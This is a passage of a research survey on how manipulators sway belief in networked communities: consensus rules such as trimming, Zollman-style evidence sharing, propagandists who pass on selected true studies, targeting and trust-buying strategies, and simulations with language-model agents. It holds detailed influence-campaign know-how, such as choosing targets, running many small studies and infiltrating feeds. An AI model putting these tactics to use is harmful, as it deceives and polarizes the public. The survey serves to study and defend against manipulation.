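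Ordinary connectivity, the number of agents one has to remove to split a network, isn't enough to guarantee agreement when agents trim. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight agents form two groups of four, and each is linked to the three others in its own group and to exactly two agents in the other. One has to remove five agents to split this network. That connectivity would guarantee agreement despite two liars if agents knew the whole network and could use more complicated methods. But if one group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and everyone trims with $F=2$, each agent discards the only two opposing values it hears and averages the rest, which all equal its own. No agent ever changes its value, even though none is lying. The network isn't 3-robust, since no member of either group has three contacts outside it. Under plain averaging, the two groups would have met at 0.5.

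Two triangles joined by three separate links fail in the same way with $F=1$. Each agent has two contacts in its own triangle and one in the other. It discards the one in the other triangle.

The robustness condition is different when the entire network has at most $F$ liars and each tells everyone the same thing. One well-connected member isn't enough to let outside values into a group, because that member might be a liar. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that honest agents always agree if and only if, for every pair of non-overlapping sets, either all the members of one set have at least $F+1$ contacts outside it, or at least $F+1$ agents in the two sets together have that many contacts outside their own set. A fully linked network of 100 agents meets this condition with up to 49 liars.

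Sparse networks can be robust too. If a newcomer listens to at least $r$ members of an $r$-robust network, the enlarged network is still $r$-robust. For example, five fully linked agents form a 3-robust network, and it stays 3-robust however many people join, as long as each listens to three existing members. The honest agents in such a network can still agree even if every agent has one lying contact. Networks in which newcomers prefer to link to popular members also grow this way, so they are robust if each newcomer makes enough links. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives systematic ways to build the most robust networks with the fewest links.

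Finding out whether an existing network is robust is much harder, since in general one has to check every pair of sets of agents. LeBlanc and colleagues tested their rule on a network of 14 agents, which has about 2.4 million such pairs. When they made its best-connected agent a liar, it drove the honest agents out of their initial range under averaging but not under trimming.

The rule can stop agents with few contacts from updating. In a $(2F+1)$-robust network, everyone has to listen to at least $2F+1$ others. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that robots with too few neighbours may discard all of them, and then never agree even when every robot is cooperating. This happens when agents trim with $F=1$ on a line where beliefs rise from one end to the other. Each agent in the middle discards both its higher and its lower neighbour, and nobody's belief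 changes.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger requirements on the network as the tradeoff for a method that agents can compute. A designer can meet these requirements by adding links, but people who use such a rule in an existing social network are limited to the links they have.

### The same barriers stop corrections

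All of these rules depend on how far an opinion is from an agent's own, or on how many contacts share it, and not on whether it is true. They therefore hold back an expert exactly as they hold back a bot. Suppose again that five mutually linked agents start at 0, and that each has one, two or five outside contacts who all hold 1. With equal weights, the members end at these beliefs:

| Rule | One outside contact each | Two | Five |
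|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tolerance of 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Trimming with $F=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority or median | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros are desirable if the outside contacts are bots, but if they are doctors correcting a dangerous belief about a medicine, the zeros mean that the group never learns the belief is wrong.

The loss can be large. In Morris's model, network structure can block a convention that is four times as good for everybody as the old one. Suppose two people who both use the old convention each gain 0.2, two who both use the new one each gain 0.8, and two who use different ones gain nothing. Switching is then worthwhile once a fifth of a person's contacts have switched. In a population made up of regions of five, each person has six contacts, and someone whose neighbouring region has adopted the new convention sees only one of those six using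 it. That is less than a fifth, so the new convention never spreads from a finite group of regions to the whole population.

Trimming is hardest on a lone member who discovers the truth. If all the others agree with one another, the discoverer's belief is the most extreme one each contact hears, and a contact who trims with $F=1$ discards it in every round. The belief can influence that contact only if a second person also reports it, or, for larger $F$, if $F+1$ people do. Trimming enough to be safe from ten liars therefore also means ignoring ten honest people who have noticed something new.

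Robust networks prevent stalemates between honest groups because, as *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains, new information can get into at least one of any two sets of agents. But they only guarantee that honest agents will agree on a value within the range of their initial values. LeBlanc and colleagues find this reasonable for sensors that all measure the same thing, since the true value is probably close to the honest readings. People's opinions, however, may all start out wrong. If all the honest agents begin at 0 and the truth is 1, even a perfectly robust network keeps them at 0.

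*Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) sets out conditions on the network under which designated leaders can bring trimming agents to a value outside the range of the agents' own beliefs. An ordinary agent moves outside that range only if more than $F$ of its contacts already hold beliefs beyond it, so there must be enough leaders in the right places. A manipulator with the same number of accounts in the same places could also lead the agents to any value.

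## Communities that share evidence rather than opinions

Agents who discard extreme opinions or follow the median can't tell an expert from a bot, because they know what others believe but not why. Philosophers of science study communities whose members share data rather than opinions. Each agent forms its belief from the results it has seen, so a manipulator has to influence that evidence.

### Choosing between two treatments

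The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the standard model in 1998, and Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Suppose doctors can choose between an old treatment, A, and a new one, B. They know that A works half the time and that B's success rate is either $p$, which is slightly above ½, or $1-p$. The true rate is $p$. In each round, every doctor treats $n$ patients with whichever treatment the doctor currently thinks is better, shares the results with contacts, and uses Bayes' rule to update on both the doctor's own results and those of the contacts.

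If $x$ of the $n$ patients who receive B recover, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that B is the better treatment by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2x-n}.$$

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. With $p = 0.6$, a study in which 4 of 10 patients recover multiplies the odds by $1.5^{-2}$, or 0.44. Doctors already know A's success rate, so results for A don't change their minds. If every doctor comes to prefer A, nobody tests B again and they never correct the mistake.

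A fixed source is harmless in this model because an agent that is permanently certain A is better never tries B, so it has no relevant data to share. Agents also pass on only their own results, so they don't count the same information twice the way averaging agents do.

### Why fewer links can make a community more reliable

Zollman describes four medical researchers whose initial beliefs that treatment B is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two test B. Each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if B is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When B is better, both will get such results 16% of the time. If all four researchers see both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and the community abandons the better treatment forever. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have been about 0.56, and she would have kept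 testing B.

Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten agents, running each network 10,000 times. A ring, in which each agent sees the results of two neighbours, found the better option most often, followed by a wheel, which is a ring with one member linked to everybody, and then a complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. When he tested every possible network of three to six agents, the fraction of possible links that existed predicted reliability better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links learned more reliably.

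Zollman's result reverses the one for averaging agents, among whom a complete network is among the best at finding the truth and disproportionately popular members are the danger. Zollman found no correlation between reliability and how unequally the links were distributed. Averaging agents only combine what they already know, while Zollman's agents have to learn by testing B, and they stop testing it once they agree on A. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck reaches only a few agents, and someone elsewhere usually keeps testing B.

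This matters only in a narrow range of conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with many more settings. Zollman had set B's success rate at 0.501 and the size of each study at 1,000 trials, which means about 46% of studies of B point the wrong way. With studies of the same size, that share falls to about 25% at a success rate of 0.51 and only about 5% at 0.525. In communities of ten, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points at 0.51 and zero from 0.525 upwards.

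Larger communities also lose the benefit of a sparse network. With 100 agents and Zollman's success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring found it in 100% of runs and took 1,977. The sparse network's advantage grows when studies are smaller, because small studies mislead more often. The sparse network was slower but never did noticeably worse in the long run.

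Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that network structure matters mainly when a question is hard to answer, and they suggest better remedies than hiding data from colleagues. Scientists can agree to collect a minimum amount of evidence before dropping an option, or some can keep testing the option they think is worse. In Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman's related model with eight agents, the complete network did better than the ring once agents experimented often enough.

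### A member with skewed data

No agent in these simulations tries to mislead the others. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) add an agent that never changes its view and whose results come from a distribution skewed towards the worse option. They conclude that such an agent prevents the community from ever converging to the truth.

A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose agents estimate B's success rate by pooling all the results they see. The true rate is 0.55, but the biased agent's trials succeed only 35% of the time. An agent that sees the biased data and the data of $h$ honest agents, itself included, ends up with an estimate of

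$$\frac{0.55\,h + 0.35}{h+1}.$$

This is below 0.55 for any $h$, so the estimate never reaches the true value. Agents choose the right treatment if their estimate is above 0.5, which happens only when $h$ is more than 3. On a ring, the biased agent's two neighbours each see two honest agents' data, so they estimate 0.48 and stop using B. In a complete network with ten honest agents, everyone estimates 0.53 and keeps using B.

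More links help here because honest data outweigh the skewed data. Rosenstock and colleagues report that connected networks were more successful in Holman and Bruner's simulations too. But links also expose more people to the biased agent. If it reports only failures, outweighing it takes more than ten honest agents. In a complete network with eight honest agents, it would mislead all of them, while on a ring it would mislead only its two neighbours.

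Holman and Bruner also propose a remedy: letting agents choose whom to trust, so that the network changes as they learn. This works better with large studies. An honest study of ten patients has three or fewer successes about 10% of the time when B's true rate is 0.55, so a biased agent's typical result looks like bad luck. In a study of 1,000 patients, an honest researcher would expect about 550 successes, give or take 16, so a report of 350 would stand out.

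However, an agent that judges sources by whether their results look plausible may ignore the people who could correct it. If it wrongly favours A, it finds honest results for B implausible. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) finds in simulations that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus, and relates this to debates about trust and disinformation.

### True results, selectively shared

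A manipulator can mislead people with unbiased data by choosing which results to share. In 1954, a committee set up by US tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that promoted research favouring the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy by adding two kinds of agent to Zollman's community. Policymakers are receiving agents who see the results of some of the scientists and run no studies of their own. They start out sceptical, with a belief in B between 0 and 0.5. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows all the policymakers only the studies in which B did worse than A.

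Every result in this model is genuine, and the policymakers update on all of them by Bayes' rule. Yet in many of the simulations, which had 4 to 50 scientists, the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better while every scientist was more than 99% sure that B was better.

Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. Suppose B's true success rate is 0.55 and each study has ten patients. On average, successes outnumber failures by one per study. But 26% of studies have fewer than five successes, and the propagandist passes on exactly those to policymakers. For every study the scientists run, policymakers therefore receive an average of 0.79 more failures than successes from the propagandist. If there are $K$ scientists and a policymaker listens to $k$ of them, the policymaker's belief tends towards the truth only if $k$ is greater than $0.79K$. With 20 scientists, that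 means listening to at least 16.

The same calculation for other study sizes shows how much the propagandist depends on small studies:

| Patients per study | Studies that point the wrong way | Share of scientists a policymaker must hear | Share needed if policymakers ignore repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Not even all of them is enough | 82% |
| 10 | 26% | 79% | 44% |
| 20 | 25% | 47% | 32% |
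| 50 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% | 8% |

The last column applies when policymakers recognize a study the propagandist is repeating and don't count it twice. Weatherall and colleagues also ran this version and found that it weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers with many links to scientists. A larger difference between the treatments has a similar effect to larger studies. If B works 70% of the time, a policymaker who sees studies of ten patients needs to hear from only 3% of the scientists.

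A larger scientific community can make manipulation easier. If a policymaker listens to ten scientists who run studies of ten patients each, the policymaker is led toward the truth when there are 12 scientists in total and away from it when there are 13 or more, because each additional scientist produces more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on. Large populations of averaging agents, by contrast, are protected by dilution.

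Links among the scientists matter only because they affect how long the scientists take to agree. The simulations stop when the scientists reach a consensus, so a longer debate helps whichever side is winning over the policymakers. When B worked 70% of the time and studies had 20 trials, policymakers did better if the scientists formed a ring, which reaches consensus slowly. When B worked 55% of the time and studies had five trials, they did better if the scientists formed a complete network, which reaches consensus quickly. The slow debate that makes scientists more reliable in Zollman's model can therefore leave the public worse informed.

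Weatherall and colleagues also consider a propagandist that runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones. It does best by making each study as small as possible. With B at 0.55 and enough resources for 1,000 trials, it can run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish about 450 failures. A single large study would have less than a one in a thousand chance of producing a result it wanted to publish. More independent scientists always help the policymakers in this version, since the propagandist can't use their results. Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's results is more effective when the community is large and the question is hard, and it is also cheaper and harder to detect.

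Even a journalist with no agenda can slow the public's learning. Suppose policymakers get all their information from a journalist who reports one study on each side in every round. If B's success rate is 0.55 and each study has ten patients, a favourable study has on average 3.55 more successes than failures, and an unfavourable one has 3.03 more failures than successes. Policymakers therefore see a net of about 0.5 more successes than failures per round, compared with 2 if the journalist had picked two studies at random. In the simulations, this balanced reporting never improved policymakers' beliefs and often made them much less accurate.

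All of this depends on the policymakers treating a selected sample as if it were a random one. A policymaker who knew what the propagandist was doing could use the propaganda as evidence for B. With 20 scientists and ten patients per study, the policymaker should receive about five unfavourable studies per round if B is better and about ten if it is worse, so consistently receiving about five would suggest that B is better. Weatherall and colleagues suggest adjusting the updating rule along these lines but leave it to future work. They also recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, which would help even people who have never heard of the propagandist.

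### A minority that resists the evidence

Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, study a manipulator of a third kind, a minority that sees the evidence but interprets it with a bias. Their 1,000 agents start with a 1% belief that the climate is warming and then observe real global temperatures for each year from 1950 to 2017. An agent calculates the warming trend $\beta$ over the years it remembers and multiplies its odds that the climate is warming by

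$$10^{\,\beta - S}.$$

Scientists remember 15 years and have a bias $S$ of zero. Contrarians have a bias of 0.015, and their three-year memory makes their trends erratic. Agents also exchange trends with one another five times a year. Another 1,000 agents, the public, hear only what scientists and contrarians tell them.

Without contrarians, the scientists are virtually certain by about 2000 that the climate is warming. Agents who remember only three years also become convinced, but contrarians, who have the bias as well, never do. Lewandowsky and colleagues then made 3%, 10% or 20% of the agents contrarian and varied how often they got to speak. The scientists reached a consensus in all nine combinations, but later than without contrarians in every combination except the one where contrarians made up 3% of the agents and 3% of the speakers.

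The public fared worse. It came to agree with the scientists even when 20% of the agents were contrarian, as long as contrarians spoke in proportion to their numbers, but when contrarians sent about half of the messages, the public was still unconvinced in 2017.

The updating formula implies that this is a delay, not a permanent failure. If the trend is a steady 0.017 degrees a year, a scientist's message multiplies a listener's odds by about 1.04 and a contrarian's by about 1.005, so even the contrarian's message raises them slightly. With five messages a year, someone who hears only scientists goes from 1% to 50% in about 24 years, while someone who hears both equally often takes about 42. The contrarians slow the public mainly by taking up time that scientists could have used, but a stronger bias or a weaker trend could turn the delay into lasting disbelief.

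Lewandowsky and colleagues note that in other models a committed minority of 10% can reverse a majority's opinion. They attribute the resilience of the scientists in their own model to the temperature record, which the contrarians can't change. The design also protects these scientists well, because contrarians send them the trend before applying the bias, while the public receives the biased interpretation. The model varies the share of attention that contrarians get, but speakers and listeners meet at random. Without a fixed network, it can't show whether clusters or popular members would make a difference.

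### When more links help

In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to its members' beliefs, because the relationship depends on what they are trying to learn. In the models above, a link gives an agent more data, which helps if those data are a fairer sample than what the agent already has. The link can hurt if it leads everyone to stop testing at the same time.

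*How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) extends Zollman's model to include citizens. In this model, when nobody is biased, a highly connected scientific community makes the public less likely to favour the correct theory, because misleading results spread quickly. When agents give more weight to evidence from people who share their views, a moderately connected community serves the public best, because poorly connected scientists have too little information to overcome the bias. Adding scientists strengthens both effects.

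Willis (2026), in *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation*, argues that under specific conditions a community can benefit when some of its members choose to isolate themselves. Those conditions are probably uncommon, given how quickly the benefit of sparse networks disappears in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations. Isolation is also a poor defence against a propagandist who selectively shares true results, since the policymakers who fare worst are those who hear from the fewest scientists.

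Other studies change the rules about evidence instead of the network's links. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), a study of AI agents that builds on Zollman's work and the propagandist model, varies which evidence the agents may use, whether its origin is recorded and whether it is available.

All these models assume that people can see each other's results, but often people see only what others do, such as which treatment a colleague prescribes. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that rational agents who keep receiving private information but observe only one another's actions can't learn faster than a fixed limit, no matter how many there are or how they are connected.

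## Manipulators who choose their position or change the network

Most of the results so far assume the links and weights are fixed. But a capable manipulator would look for the best place to enter a network, try to gain followers, and open more accounts when one isn't enough. How much the network still protects its members then depends largely on how difficult or expensive these moves are.

### Choosing a position

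With a single source and pure averaging, the source's position affects only how fast everyone adopts its opinion. Ghaderi and Srikant suggest choosing the agents with the most contacts as fixed sources, since many others then hear a source directly.

Position matters much more when there are rivals. In the placement problem of *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013), some fixed sources already hold 0, and the manipulator turns one ordinary agent into a fixed source that holds 1 to maximize the total of the final beliefs.

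Suppose ten agents stand in a line, each weighs its neighbours equally, and a rival stands just beyond the left end. If the manipulator takes over the agent next to the rival, it cuts the rival off and the other nine agents all end at 1. If it takes over the agent at the far end, the other nine average only 0.5. With a second rival just beyond the right end, the other nine average 0.5 whichever agent the manipulator takes over. In a star with a rival at the hub, taking over a leaf changes no other agent's opinion, since the other leaves listen only to the hub.

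The manipulator's best targets also depend on how attached agents are to their native opinions. *Resisting Influence* (2018) studies a voter model in which agents spontaneously return to their native opinion with some probability. The best targets are hubs when this probability is low and the agents with the fewest contacts when it is high.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives a similar result and shows why. Suppose a star network has ten leaves, and everyone starts at opinion 0 and weighs their contacts equally. A source that holds opinion 1 can become an extra contact of either the hub or one leaf. The table shows the sum of everyone's shifts, so a total of 1 is equivalent to one person moving all the way from 0 to 1.

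| Attachment | Source contacts the hub | Source contacts a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.10 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The hub passes the message on to everybody, but it gives the source only an eleventh of its attention because it has ten other contacts. The leaf gives the source half of its attention. When attachment is strong, little of the message survives being passed on, so the attention of the person who hears it directly matters most.

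The cost of targeting each person can matter as much as the network. In an example from Mostagir and colleagues, three ordinary agents stand in a line with an informed agent at one end. The manipulator gains 1 for every agent it misleads and pays 1.2 for every agent it targets. Agents choose wrongly once their belief in the falsehood exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.35, the manipulator does best by targeting the two outer ordinary agents, which misleads all three for a profit of 0.6. If the threshold is only 0.2, it does best by targeting one agent, which misleads two for a profit of 0.8. In this example, making people easier to mislead therefore reduces the number misled from three to two.

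A manipulator doesn't need a map of the whole network. Cianfanelli and colleagues design interventions using only statistics, such as how many people have a given number of contacts and a given level of stubbornness. In some of their numerical tests on fixed networks, these interventions came close to the best possible ones.

People whose opinions harden over time can also be manipulated. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2018) models people who respond less and less to new posts. Under fairly general conditions, how fast they harden doesn't affect their final opinions, which depend only on the network and on who the stubborn agents are. On real Twitter networks of tens of thousands of users, a few well-placed stubborn agents shifted the final opinions noticeably.

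### Gaining trust

The attainability theorem assumes that campaigns can shift trust but does not specify how. *Trust and manipulation in social networks* (Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2016) models these shifts as the result of effort. In each period, one randomly chosen agent may exert effort $\alpha$ on another agent. The target adds $\alpha$ to the weight it gives the manipulator, then divides all its weights by $1+\alpha$ so that they again add up to one. An effort of 1 therefore raises the weight given to a stranger from 0 to 0.5. The new weights last until somebody changes them again.

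Manipulators in this model are ordinary members who want others to agree with them, and they also listen. In an example from the 2014 version of the paper, Förster and colleagues give agents 1, 2 and 3 starting beliefs of 10, 5 and −5. Agents 1 and 2 listen to each other, and agent 3 listens only to itself. Without manipulation, the first two would settle at 8.33 and agent 3 would stay at −5. Each agent wants the others' next beliefs to be close to its own current one, and exerting effort $\alpha$ lowers its utility by $\alpha^2$ plus a fixed 0.1.

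Agent 1 gets the first chance and spends 2.54 on agent 3, which then gives agent 1 a weight of 0.72. After everyone has averaged once, the beliefs are 9, 7 and 5.76. Agent 3 gets the next chance, and its best move is to spend 0.75 on agent 1. All three now influence one another, directly or indirectly, and their beliefs converge to about 7.67. Further manipulation isn't worth the fixed charge because their beliefs are already close.

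Manipulation has brought a divided society to a consensus, but agent 3's initial view has only 9% of the weight in it. If agent 3 had never had its turn, it would have ended at 8.33 with no influence. Förster and colleagues prove that, in general, when a member of one sending group wins the trust of a member of another, the second group stops being a sending group and its members become receivers.

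Manipulators always gain long-run influence in this model, and sometimes their targets do too. Suppose agent 2 splits its trust equally between agent 1, who gives half of its own trust to agent 2, and agent 3, who gives agent 2 only a tenth. Agents 1 and 2 then each have 14% of the influence on the consensus. If agent 1 exerts an effort of 1 on agent 2, agent 2's weight on agent 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and agent 1's influence rises to 30%. Agent 2's influence also rises, to 20%, because it has moved some of its trust from agent 3 to agent 1, who trusts it more.

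An attacker can also change link weights by amounts too small to notice. *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks* (2021) considers an attacker who slightly adjusts the weights according to each agent's current opinion. In an evenly split population, an agent normally switches opinion with probability ½. The attack raises that probability by $\epsilon/2$ for agents who hold the unwanted opinion and lowers it by the same amount for the others.

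In simulations, larger and denser networks were more vulnerable to this attack, even though size protected a society from a single loud member. In a fully connected network with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a switch towards the attacker's opinion is about 2% more likely than a switch away from it. Starting from an even split, the attacker's opinion takes over a group of 100 about 73% of the time and a group of 1,000 more than 99.9% of the time. Chance takes longer to bring a larger group to consensus, so a tiny bias has more time to accumulate.

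### Sowing discord on a budget

Gaitonde and colleagues studied an adversary with a budget of $R^2$ for changing people's internal views. When they counted both the variation in opinions and the disagreement across links as damage, $\lambda_2$ limited how much the adversary could do. The result was less intuitive when they counted only the disagreement.

Suppose two people are joined by a link of weight $w$, and an adversary pushes their internal views in opposite directions. If $w$ is close to zero, their opinions stay far apart, but the link is too weak for the gap to add much disagreement. If $w$ is large, they pull each other's opinions close together. Disagreement is greatest at $w = ½$, where it reaches $R^2/4$.

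The same trade-off applies to every network. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the network's Laplacian matrix belongs to a pattern of opinions. Discussion shrinks that pattern by a factor of $1+\lambda$, and the disagreement left across the links is at most

$$R^2\,\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2},$$

which is never more than $R^2/4$ and reaches that level when $\lambda = 1$. The adversary picks the pattern whose eigenvalue makes this largest.

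The most divisive attack depends on how strongly people trust their neighbours, even in a ring of four. If the link weights are 0.1, giving neighbours opposite views all the way round causes a disagreement of $0.20R^2$, while splitting the ring into two opposed halves causes only $0.14R^2$. If the link weights are 1, the alternating pattern causes $0.16R^2$ and the two halves cause $0.22R^2$. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that every pattern except complete agreement is the most divisive at some strength of trust, so a defender can't find the most dangerous split from the list of links alone.

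Bottlenecks matter again if the discord persists, with the opinions people hold after one election becoming their internal views for the next. The total disagreement over all future rounds is then at most $R^2/(2+\lambda_2)$. The worst split is always the one corresponding to $\lambda_2$, typically along a bottleneck, because disagreement across it fades most slowly.

An adversary may also be limited in how many people it can reach. If everyone starts at 0 and it can move the internal views of $k$ people by at most 1 each, the disagreement can't exceed $k/4$. Gaitonde and colleagues describe a network that comes close to this limit. In a complete network of 1,000 people with link weights of 1/1,000, moving ten people's internal views from 0 to 1 causes a disagreement of 2.475, against a limit of 2.5. Doubling the number of people moved therefore roughly doubles the disagreement, and even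 the smallest campaign causes some.

### Infiltration in simulated social media

Social media users scroll through a feed and pass some of it on, rather than averaging numbers. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulated how information spreads through a real network when a bad actor controls some of the accounts. The most damaging tactic was infiltration, getting genuine users to follow the fake accounts. Flooding the network with appealing low-quality posts made the damage worse.

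A simple example suggests why infiltration comes first. If a user follows a bot and 99 people who each post once a day, the bot fills 1% of the user's feed by posting once a day and about 9% by posting ten times. But flooding gets the bot no attention from users who don't follow it.

Truong and colleagues also found that influential accounts make a community more vulnerable, but that bad actors did less harm when they concentrated on influential or otherwise vulnerable users, contrary to the usual advice to target hubs. One possible reason is that popular users share many followers, so a campaign aimed at them keeps reaching the same people.

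*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) found something similar with language-model agents. The agents, mostly running GPT-4.1-mini, discussed a topic on networks taken from Reddit and Twitter and on an artificial network. Each agent had an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity. At each step, one agent wrote a short post, and more active agents were more likely to be chosen. Every agent that received the post then reported a new opinion.

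The manipulators wanted to polarize the network, not to win it over. The researchers chose two, four or six existing users, moved each to whichever extreme it already leaned towards, and made it more active and more stubborn. They compared four ways of choosing these users:

- at random
- by the number of people they reach
- by how often they lie on the shortest paths between others
- by community, which spreads the manipulators over large, moderate communities on both sides of the question and picks well-connected members who already lean the community's way

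Choosing by community consistently produced the most polarization, averaged over ten runs. More manipulators made polarization grow faster and end higher. Manipulators whose opinions never moved raised polarization far more than those who could still be persuaded. With persuadable manipulators, polarization often drifted back towards the level without manipulation. The trends held with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek models, though the size of the effects differed.

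The results are shown as charts of polarization over time, without a table of effect sizes. Polarization is measured as the variance of everyone's opinions, including the manipulators'. In a network of 100 otherwise neutral people, three manipulators at each extreme would raise the variance from 0 to 0.06 without persuading anybody. This inflates the gap between the attacked networks and the baseline, but it can't explain the differences between ways of choosing manipulators, because each used the same number.

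Manipulation worked better on networks with clear communities whose members already agreed with each other. In Mostagir and colleagues' model, homophily made people easier to mislead because it kept them away from informed agents. Here, it gave a manipulator groups that were easy to push further in the direction they already leaned.

### What defenders can change

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues gave every agent some extra random contacts, which reduced polarization under attack but did not bring it back to the level without manipulators. In theory, extra links can do more, but perhaps only when there are very many. Mostagir and colleagues blend a ring with a complete network and prove that manipulation disappears suddenly once the complete network makes up enough of the mixture.

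The threshold can be very high. Suppose that a tenth of a large society is informed, that these people occupy one unbroken stretch of the ring, and that the principal can afford to target everyone else. If people choose wrongly once they assign the falsehood a probability above 50%, the complete network has to make up at least 83% of the mixture. If only a hundredth are informed, it has to make up 98%. Adding a few new links between strangers would fall far short of either figure.

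**Shielding people.** Gaitonde and colleagues assume a defender can't change the network but can make some people harder to influence, for instance by teaching them to recognise fake news. The defender decides how much effort the adversary needs to change each person's view, but the total across everyone is fixed. The adversary then makes its best attack. Gaitonde and colleagues show how to compute the defender's best allocation efficiently.

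Allocating protection well helps a little against an adversary who wants to create discord. On a line of three people with link weights of 1, moving some protection from the middle person to the two ends reduces the worst disagreement from $0.25R^2$ to $0.22R^2$. No allocation helps against an adversary who wants to move everyone in the same direction, because the effort needed to shift all internal views by the same amount depends only on the total protection.

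Defenders can also lower the weight people give to suspicious contacts. Trust scores did this for language-model agents, but they backfired when the attacker first earned a good score by behaving honestly.

**Counter-sources.** Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested moderators who always post neutral content and contrarian moderators who take the side opposite to their neighbours' majority. Contrarians generally worked better against manipulators, but could increase polarization when there were no manipulators. Averaging would produce the same pattern. An agent that averages only a manipulator at 1 and a neutral moderator at 0, with equal weight, ends at 0.5. Replacing the neutral moderator with a contrarian at −1 brings the agent to 0. Without the manipulator, the contrarian would pull the agent towards the extreme at −1.

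Neither kind of moderator restored the original level of polarization. Under pure averaging, a counter-source could restore it only by luck, because it can at most replace part of the manipulator's influence with its own.

Raising everyone's activity had a notable effect in the same simulations. If six manipulators with an activity of 1 share a network with 194 people whose average activity is 0.1, the manipulators write 24% of all posts. If everyone else's activity rises by 0.3, the manipulators' share falls to 7%. The defender can do this without knowing who the manipulators are.

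The network stayed fixed in these experiments, and the manipulators did not react to the countermeasures. *Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (2023) models a more realistic contest as a Stackelberg game, in which an adversary alters the network while a controller tries to steer people's opinions.

### Protections that an adaptive manipulator can't easily remove

The close-knit group of five described earlier, in which each member had one outside contact, was safe from bots under majority rule. But a manipulator who can win new followers can convert the group one member at a time. The first member has four friends at 0, so it needs five bots among its contacts to switch to 1. The second has three friends at 0 and one at 1, so it needs three bots. The third needs one bot, and the last two then follow their friends. Converting the whole group this way takes nine new links,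 while attacking all five members separately would take 25.

Trimming with $F=1$ fails even sooner. Its guarantee no longer holds once one member follows two bots, because that member can discard only one of them and its belief starts to rise. A second member who follows one bot discards that bot but keeps the first member's raised belief. The other three now follow two members with higher beliefs than their own and can discard only one. All five end at 1 after three new links.

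Under these rules, the manipulator still needs more accounts as groups grow. To win over a fully linked group of 50 under majority rule, it needs 50 bots, all of which one person must be willing to follow, and 650 new links in total. Under pure averaging, one bot with one follower would be enough.

A manipulator can also overcome an agent's private evidence. In the rain example, the agent became certain of rain on sunny days only once it gave a source a weight of about 0.56. Under Förster and colleagues' rule, a stranger could reach that weight with a single effort of about 1.3.

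Attachment holds up best against clever placement. Suppose that everyone has the same number of contacts, that listening is mutual, and that each agent keeps an attachment of $\gamma$ and divides the rest of its weight equally among its contacts. Adding up all the final beliefs shows that $k$ fixed sources can cause a total shift of at most

$$k\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

complete conversions, wherever they sit. With an attachment of 0.2, that is four per account, so a manipulator who wants to move a million people by an average of 0.1 needs at least 25,000 accounts. A celebrity with far more contacts than anyone else can exceed this limit, and so can a manipulator who buys trust. But even if an agent gives the manipulator all the weight it doesn't keep for its initial view, its belief moves only 80% of the way.

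Only a manipulator who can change the initial views themselves, as in Gaitonde and colleagues' model, gets round this protection.

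## Experiments with people and measurements of real networks

A close-knit group can resist a bot indefinitely if its members adopt the majority opinion they hear, but not if they average the opinions they hear. Experimenters can test which rule describes people better. Most have done so by giving a small group a question with a known answer, deciding who hears whom, and watching how the answers change.

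### Averaging or reasoning

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, one of Mexico's top universities. In each session, seven people tried to work out which of two bags the experimenters had picked. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each player got a private hint that was right five times out of seven. Everyone then guessed at the same time, saw what their contacts had guessed, and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Players had a map of the network but didn't know who the others were. Villagers could earn just under a day's wage.

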